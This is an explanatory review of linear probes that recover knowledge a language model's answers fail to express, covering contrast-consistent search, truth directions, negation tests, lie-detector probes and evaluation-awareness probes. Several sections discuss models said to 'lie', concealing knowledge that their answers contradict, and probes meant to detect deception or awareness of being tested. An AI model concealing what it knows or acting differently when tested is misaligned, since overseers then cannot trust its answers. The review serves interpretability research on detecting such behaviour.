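# Linear probes that recover knowledge a language model's outputs fail to express

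## How a probe reads a model, and what it takes to show hidden knowledge

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers carry. When the network is a language model, a program that continues text one piece at a time, the probe uses only the model's internal state to predict some property of the text, such as a word's class or whether a statement is true. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue what language models learn about grammar. It has since drawn wider attention because probes sometimes recover the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one.

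*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving the musician Sting, who became famous in a band called The Police. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model assigned a high probability to "yes", but a linear probe on the model's internal state rated "no" as more likely.

A probe's score alone is not enough to show that the model had the right answer and failed to give it, and few of the disagreements that Liu and colleagues found were as clear-cut as this one. Judging such cases requires knowing what the probe takes as input, which of the model's outputs it is compared with, and how easily a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

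### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), each vector has 1,600 entries.

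These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both animals and sport and lose the animal ones once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the sentence. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

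h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

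Layers add to the stream, so something written early can persist to the end whether or not any later component reads it. The output layer is a linear map, so the model has to arrange its final vectors in a way that weighted sums can separate. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that simple probes succeed on a deep nonlinear system because of such linear interfaces. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual one. It reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe worked too. This is a toy model, but it suggests that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form.

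### The probe

For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. w·h is the sum of the activation values, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability.

For an activation with only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. For a second activation, (0.5, 1, 1.5), the total is −1.7 and the probability is about 0.15. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each activation lies.

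The weights come from training. Liu and colleagues took questions paired with candidate answers, labelled each pair correct or incorrect, ran the pairs through GPT2-XL and GPT-J (two openly available models) and recorded the final hidden state in the last layer. They then used logistic regression to find the w and b that best matched the labels. They measured accuracy on questions outside the training set. Any probing study needs at least this check, because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. The language model does not change while the probe is trained.

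A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the model typically answers from a prompt with no examples. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from this training.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an intermediate layer, as if computation stopped there, and lists the top-ranked tokens. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. For the input "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. At early layers it often gave nonsense. Barez and colleagues point out that the method assumes intermediate layers store information in the format the output layer expects, though they may not. Like a probe, the logit lens gives evidence of what can be recovered from an activation,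 but it does not test whether the model uses that information.

### What counts as the model's answer

"The model got it wrong" can mean several things. Suppose that after the Sting question the model assigns token probabilities of 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No", with the other half spread over words such as "The" and "Sting". A forced choice is limited to the permitted options and rescales their probabilities, so "Yes" is chosen, with 0.60 against 0.40 for "No". A sampled answer is text the model generates freely, and it might begin "Sting is an English musician" and never make the error.

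On two of their three datasets, Liu and colleagues used forced choice, rescaling the model's probabilities over the strings "true" and "false". *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that earlier models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to score, and researchers ranked the options by probability instead. That reason no longer applies to models trained to follow instructions, and *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these models' first-token probabilities are a poor guide to their written answers and more sensitive to the format of the prompt.

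Free text can also understate what a model has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested linguistic knowledge both by asking models to judge sentences and by measuring the probabilities the models assigned to them. The probability measurements generally gave better results. A model can answer a question about grammar incorrectly even though its probabilities follow the rule. Before crediting a probe with finding hidden knowledge, researchers should therefore check that an ordinary measurement of the output does not also find it.

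The scoring method can also produce a gap between a probe and a model's answers when the model is merely biased towards one response. Many studies report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold for "yes". A model that answers "yes" to every question gets 50% on a balanced test, but if its probability of "yes" is even slightly higher for every true statement than for any false one, its AUROC is 1. A fair comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the model's answers.

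### Why decoding is cheap

An activation holds thousands of numbers, which together retain a great deal about the input. A probe trained to detect truth can succeed by picking up anything that correlates with truth in the training set, such as topic or word frequency. This problem gets worse as the classifier becomes more flexible. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that if an activation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In that case the probe has learned the task itself, from activations that are little more than a copy of the text.

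Hewitt and Liang also gave the probe a control task, whose answers the model could not contain. The real task was to label each word in a corpus with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

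A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it learned the control's meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. This difference is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, though 71.2% on meaningless labels is still substantial. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify the word there.

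*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to this control design, because real language does not assign labels word by word. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the ideal way to solve the control is to memorise each word's label. Later researchers have tended to keep the principle but design controls to test for the shortcut that worries them most. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether patching a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes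 beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other, which rules out position as the whole explanation.

A random-label control doesn't establish what a successful probe has detected. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) put 1,000 questions to each of nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, once with the proper image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last text token to distinguish the two conditions. In eight models, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each condition, was at least 0.996 at every layer. In the ninth, Llama-3.2-11B, which feeds image information into the text stream by a different route, it reached 1.00 by the fourth layer. With random labels, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance and did not exceed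 0.53 at any layer of the three models they checked.

When shown the black rectangle, Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer to 1.1% of the questions and otherwise refused or remarked on the missing image. Molmo2-4B invented an answer to 99.4%, and the other seven models fell in between. Near-perfect decodability is therefore of little use in predicting whether a model will invent an answer.

Hong and Quan rightly conclude only that the hidden states register that the image is blank, so a failure to register it cannot explain the invented answers. The probe does not show that this signal affects the model's decision, and it finds no hidden answer, because a black rectangle contains none. A black frame is also about as easy to detect as any input could be.

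Earlier versions of Hong and Quan's paper tested whether a model had committed to an answer by comparing the probability of its own response with that of stock refusal sentences. A model's own response nearly always has the higher probability, even when it is itself a refusal, so the test misclassified 4,299 explicit refusals as answers. When Hong and Quan read the responses directly, the share of cases in which a model registered the blank image but still fabricated an answer fell from 75.9% to 28.1%.

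### Testing use by intervention

To learn whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activation and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe three main techniques for doing this.

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v may be the probe's own w, or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. In the toy example above, adding 0.5 × w to the first activation raises the probe's output from 0.69 to 0.97. Adding a positive multiple of w always raises the probe's output, so this rise is not evidence that the model uses the direction. If the model's answers also change, the direction has some causal influence, although a large α may also disturb other features or affect the answers through a route the model does not normally take.

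Ablation removes the direction w from h by subtracting h's component along w. After that, w·h is zero for every input, so the toy probe always returns 0.57. If the model's performance then drops, it was relying on something along that direction. If performance stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path.

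Activation patching uses an activation from a real run of the model instead of an artificial one. The researcher runs the model on input A, saves an activation or just its component along the probe's direction, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes input B. If the output for B shifts towards the output for A, the patched component carries information that affects the model's output. The result depends on choosing the right layer and token position. Researchers usually use ablation to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and patching to test whether it is sufficient.

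Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used a form of patching to show how much a direction that decodes information can differ from the one the model uses. They studied the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier research had established that this model contains a direction for birth year that affects its output, so if a probe misses that direction, the fault is in the probe. For each pair of people, the researchers replaced one person's activation component along the probe's direction with the other's, and checked whether the model's continuation of "was born in 19" moved to the other person's decade. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), and a direction optimised directly for the success of this replacement.

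| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction optimised for the transplant | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Intervening along the direction that decoded best left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while each of the other two directions roughly halved it.

The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

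w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is how much the activations vary along it, λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Imagine a direction along which activations barely change, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty its weight is 10. A direction that matters, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, gets a weight of 0.5, so the irrelevant one dominates the probe. With the penalty that worked best on Llama (λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, so λ/n = 1.25), the weights become about 0.0008 and 0.22, and the order reverses.

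Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these probes on the same 8,000 prompts, and the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so part of the least-squares probe's low decoding error must come from memorising noise. To rule out sampling noise, they repeated the comparison on a tiny transformer for which they could list every possible input up to eight tokens. The least-squares probe again decoded best, and its directions were almost at right angles (89.8°) to those that controlled the output. A study that reports only a probe's accuracy, however high, therefore doesn't rule out that the probe reads directions the model doesn't use to produce its output.

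### Three questions for every case

The experiments in the following sections differ in subject and method, and the same three questions apply to all of them.

To show that information is decodable, a probe should recover it from activations on examples outside its training set, and should do clearly better than a control that could succeed by memorising or exploiting a shortcut. If it does, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

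Showing that a model uses the information a probe recovers requires intervention, because a correlation between the probe's output and the model's behaviour is not enough. Changing the activation along the relevant direction should change the model's behaviour in the way the information predicts.

Information is reportable if the model states it correctly when asked in some ordinary way. One failed prompt is weak evidence that the model can't do this. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails across different wordings, in both free-text and forced-choice formats, and over several samples.

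For the Sting example, the answer to the first question is yes, but the answers to the others are incomplete. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the model's activations, so their study doesn't show whether the information behind the probe's "no" had any effect on the model. They also used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought better ones probably exist, so the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

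People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can tell visual stimuli apart at better than chance in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. A model would show the same outward pattern if it acted on information in its activations but denied having it or failed to state it.

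## Truth probes that contradict the model's answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) made disagreements like the one over Sting a subject of research a year before Liu and colleagues published their example. Burns and colleagues were concerned that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human mistakes, and that one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters can't detect. An ordinary probe can't be trained on questions that people can't answer reliably, because nobody has the labels. Burns and colleagues instead looked for a property that any representation of truth should have and most other representations should lack. They used the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

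### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation is meant to remove the second difference. The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose the "Yes" texts average 5 along some direction and the "No" texts average 1. A "Yes" text at 5.3 becomes 0.3, and a "No" text at 0.8 becomes −0.2. This removes the large gap due to the endings, and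 the small differences that remain may reflect truth.

A linear probe then maps each normalised activation to a probability. Its training uses no labels and minimises the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. These should add up to 1 but total 1.1, so the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, which brings the loss to 0.10. The confidence term is needed because a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have a consistency term of 0. That probe's confidence term is 0.25 per pair, compared with 0.0025 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. To answer the question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.75 here, so the answer is "yes".

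Assigning a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 gives the same loss as assigning them 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so CCS's accuracy can't fall below 50%. They also outlined a way to identify the "true" end without labels.

They tested six models on ten datasets, which covered topics from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 62.8% for the models' own answers. When the researchers shifted each model's threshold so that it gave both answers equally often, its accuracy rose to 67.2%. A little over half of the probe's lead had therefore come from the models' bias towards one answer. A supervised probe reached 83.7%. (These averages omit one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the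 ten datasets.)

Burns and colleagues then tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions, expecting the models to continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models. But in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seem to have kept the right answers while the output lost some of them.

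This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer, and the CCS figures come from the encoder. The misleading prefix cut CCS accuracy on the decoder's activations from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the direct answers. The information was intact in the encoder but had degraded by the time the model was ready to answer. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect. The misleading prefix may therefore have hurt the model because it was unusual, not because the model imitated its errors. They did not test models that actively lie, but later researchers did, by instructing or training models to say false things.

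### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues used labelled answers and tried to change what the model said. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question–answer pairs.

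Each head in an attention module adds its own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer. Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, although the model often gives false answers to the same questions.

"Inference-Time Intervention" reports a 40% gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy on TruthfulQA. The gap is wider, at about 52 points, if the accuracy of the probe on the best attention head is compared with the 31.6% of generated answers that the paper's results list as true. Part of the gap is a difference between recognising a true answer and producing one, which are not equally hard. The probe judges a ready-made answer, and calling every answer false would score about 56%, since the dataset has about 4.1 false answers for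 every 3.2 true ones. The model has to compose an answer to a question that was written to elicit a false one.

For each of the 48 attention heads with the best probes, Li and colleagues computed the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true answers. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of that vector to the head's activation at every token it generated. The share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1% in LLaMA and from 32.7% to 66.6% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. "I have no comment" counts as a true answer, and stronger steering produced more such replies, so the researchers also used a combined score for truth and informativeness. This score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca.

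Not every direction worked. In a separate comparison, the researchers tuned the strength for each one:

| Direction added | True answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Random | 32.3% |
| CCS | 34.7% |
| The probe's own weights | 36.3% |
| Difference between the averages | 45.1% |

The probe's weights, which were chosen to separate true from false, affected the model's output little more than a random direction did. Emneby and colleagues found the same mismatch with birth years, where the direction that best decoded the year had no effect on the output.

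The paper's baselines suggest that even without steering, LLaMA could have given many of the same answers with a better prompt. When the researchers put example questions and answers in the prompt instead of steering, 49.5% of the model's answers were true, slightly more than with steering. Combining the two gave 53.5%. Steering also made almost no difference to the model's multiple-choice accuracy (25.7% before, 25.9% after), while the examples raised it to 32.5%.

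### How often the probe and the answer really conflict

By late 2023, some researchers had concluded from such gaps that language models "lie". Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation by examining the confidence of the probe and the model whenever they disagreed, and sorted the disagreements into three groups.

In one kind of disagreement, called confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For a question whose correct answer is "no", the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives "no" 0.55. The probe is scored as correct, but it has hardly found a firm belief that the model is concealing.

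In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, as in the Sting example. Liu and colleagues took the term from earlier papers and say they don't mean it to imply any intention on the model's part.

In cases of heterogeneity, the probe and the model do better on different groups of questions. The probe is more accurate overall if it does better on the larger group.

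They ran the comparison on three datasets: BoolQ (general yes/no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims).

| Model and dataset | Direct answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
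| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in every case, by margins from under 1 point to over 20. But on BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many in which the probe was wrong and the model right. For the last column, which shows the effect of heterogeneity, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. This mixture beat the probe in four of the six cases, so the model's answers contained correct information that the linear probe had missed.

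Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its direct answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu and colleagues don't say how much of the gap this explains, and calibration can affect accuracy only if it changes which answer gets the higher probability. A bias towards "true" would have this effect, and GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is consistent with one. Burns and colleagues had corrected for that kind of bias by moving the threshold, which closed about half of their gap.

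Since the probe had the advantage of training, Liu and colleagues also trained the model, fine-tuning GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs. This eliminated the probe's lead on two of the three datasets. The fine-tuned model's direct answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

### The negation test

All of this assumes that the probe tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this assumption with statements negated by the word "not". They rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced that spring, using activations from three late layers of LLaMA-30B. These probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on true and false statements about several subjects, such as animals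 and cities, and tested them on a subject left out of training.

The probes were right 81–83% of the time on statements of scientific fact. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements from that set, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

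A score of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes were systematically reversing their answers. They must have learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. That feature may be word association. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" often appear together, so a probe that detects familiar combinations will label the sentence true with or without the "not".

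CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% on pairs made of a statement and its negation, although its loss was close to zero. In one layer the probe gave the plain statements an average of 0.990 and the negated ones 0.012, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the consistency rule perfectly. Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer. A linear probe couldn't have found the same solution, because after normalisation both groups have the same average weighted sum, so no weights can put every plain statement above the threshold and every negated one below it. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for several variants, so a linear probe may have failed in some other way.

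They also argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. People can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and those statements also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and found in textbooks. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would pass every test built from such statements. Adding logical constraints doesn't rule out this probe, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't both, also add up to 1.

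Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered the negation result that October in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and studied three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the middle-sized model, true and false statements separated along a line, but in early layers the direction for negated statements was opposite to the direction for plain ones. The two directions became perpendicular a few layers later and aligned in later layers still. The model seemed to represent something like association in its early layers and something closer to truth in its later ones.

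Training a probe on statements together with their opposites prevents it from using association as a guide to truth. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, this improved the probes' accuracy on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" got over 95% on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. In negated statements about cities, truth and likelihood are negatively correlated (−0.63). For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on sets like this one.

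They then added the truth direction to the activations for false statements and checked whether the model labelled them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. In the middle-sized model, the direction computed from the difference between averages scored 0.85, and the one from logistic regression scored 0.33. The direction for likely text scored 0.70, even though it was poor at telling true from false. Likelihood and truth are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) on the Spanish statements used for this test, so the intervention doesn't distinguish the two directions well.

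Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four more recent models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe was accurate on both. Layer depth therefore explains some of the failures in earlier studies but not all, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their probes and statements also differed from Marks and Tegmark's, and either difference could be responsible for the remaining failures.

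*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) advises against concluding from a below-chance probe score alone that the truth has disappeared from a deceiving model's activations. The probe may be reversed, in which case the researcher only has to flip its sign, but has to know when to do so.

### Whichever feature stands out most

The second objection concerns probes trained without labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, December 2023) proves that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss, 0. This probe gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is 0 because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0.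 A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, has a counterpart with the same loss that classifies questions by any chosen property.

The theorems don't prove that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods had worked well without the added words, but now did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and clustering both sorted the prompts by the added word. So did many of the CCS probes, though others trained on the same data from different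 random starting points did not.

A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert, in a sentence like "Alice thinks it is positive." Her opinion was random. The probes accurately predicted her opinion but not the sentiment of the review. In a third version, the model had to infer Alice's view from worked examples, in which she classified texts correctly unless they were about a company. She misclassified those because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they performed well on other subjects. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer.

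The experiments establish that unsupervised probes follow whatever is most prominent in the activations, but not that the probes found a simulated person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the explicit version, a probe could succeed by checking whether the prompt contains one of the words "positive" and "negative" twice or each of them once. The effect also depends on the model. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result.

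CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA uses no rule about statements and their negations. Burns and colleagues had already found that the top principal component reached 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS, so the rule that motivated CCS contributed little to its accuracy.

The most effective of several answers to this objection is to train the probe on labels. Farquhar and colleagues trained a supervised probe for comparison, and it worked well in all their experiments. The sentiment of the reviews could still be decoded when the prompt contained Alice or a banana, but the unsupervised methods had picked a different feature. A supervised probe needs labeled answers, however, and CCS was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

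Burns had also suggested that if a model has only a few features that behave like truth, a researcher can list them and work out which one represents what the model itself believes. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and all of these beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge.

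*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a third answer, which is to change the normalisation. It notes that CCS removes only the most prominent difference, the one between the two endings, and that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Normalising the banana prompts and the shed prompts separately would remove the shift between them. This can help with features that sort the data into visible groups, but a character's beliefs may not sort it this way.

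Simulated characters have since caused problems for probes intended as lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier papers, and many failed to flag the false answers. The failures were clearest when the true and false answers came from the same character, because a probe then can't succeed just by detecting which character the model is playing.

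### Prompts and nuisance features

Two papers from the second half of 2026 measure how much a probe depends on its builder's choices. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual method subtracts the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, but it doesn't specify how either set of prompts should be worded.

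Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.3749. The choice of wording also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. In a family of four Qwen models, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one wording for ordinary use and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. A word-counting classifier with no access to any model's activations distinguished test wordings from ordinary-use wordings in the test set with an AUROC of 0.993.

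Noël made these measurements for evaluation awareness and, in part, for refusal, but not for truth. Many truth directions, including those of Marks and Tegmark, also come from subtracting one average from another, but they compare statements within a fixed template, which leaves less room for the wording to vary. Still, there is direct evidence that truth probes depend on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that an instruction to interpret each question literally improved the accuracy of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA in Chinchilla. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction considerably and could make factual probes generalise better. None of these researchers varied the wording as systematically as Noël did, so the size of the effect on truth probes remains uncertain. Noël estimates that a fair comparison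 between models takes about nine or ten prompts, whereas researchers normally use one, and recommends reporting the score for each prompt along with the score of a direction that carries no relevant information.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why a probe with a high AUROC may still measure something besides truth. Suppose a probe's score is T + 0.6 × N, where T is 1 for true statements and N is 1 for widely believed ones. True statements score 1 or 1.6, and false ones score 0 or 0.6. Every true statement outranks every false one, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a probe that measures only truth. But a false statement scores 0.6 higher if it is widely believed. Klein calls a property like N a nuisance.

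To measure the nuisance's influence, Klein trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and edited the input text to change only the nuisance. One set of probes judged whether a restaurant review praised the service. The nuisance was the opinion of the food, which matched the opinion of the service in 90% of the training reviews. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent AUROC, rewriting only the sentence about the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance from bad service to good. The shift came largely from the training data. When Klein trained on data where the nuisance was unrelated to the target, the net shift almost vanished in three of the four settings. It shrank less in the restaurant reviews, where the model's representations of food and service overlap.

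None of Klein's probes targeted truth, but the early truth probes had the same fault in their training data. In a set of plain statements about cities, the true statements are exactly the ones that pair associated terms, and adding negated versions breaks this link. Klein concludes that researchers should name the likely nuisances and test for each one, which is "narrower than 'probes are invalid.'"

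### Which claims still stand

Marks and Tegmark's probes pass that test for negation and for likely text. Probes trained on number comparisons also work on Spanish translations, which share neither their subject nor their wording, so a quirk of one dataset can't explain their success. The probes haven't been shown to separate truth from common belief because, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, all their statements are uncontroversial. TruthfulQA does separate the two, and Li and colleagues' best probe reached 83.3% on it, but they trained that probe on TruthfulQA itself, so it could have learned how the benchmark's true answers tend to be phrased. A stricter test would train a probe on plain facts and apply it to popular misconceptions.

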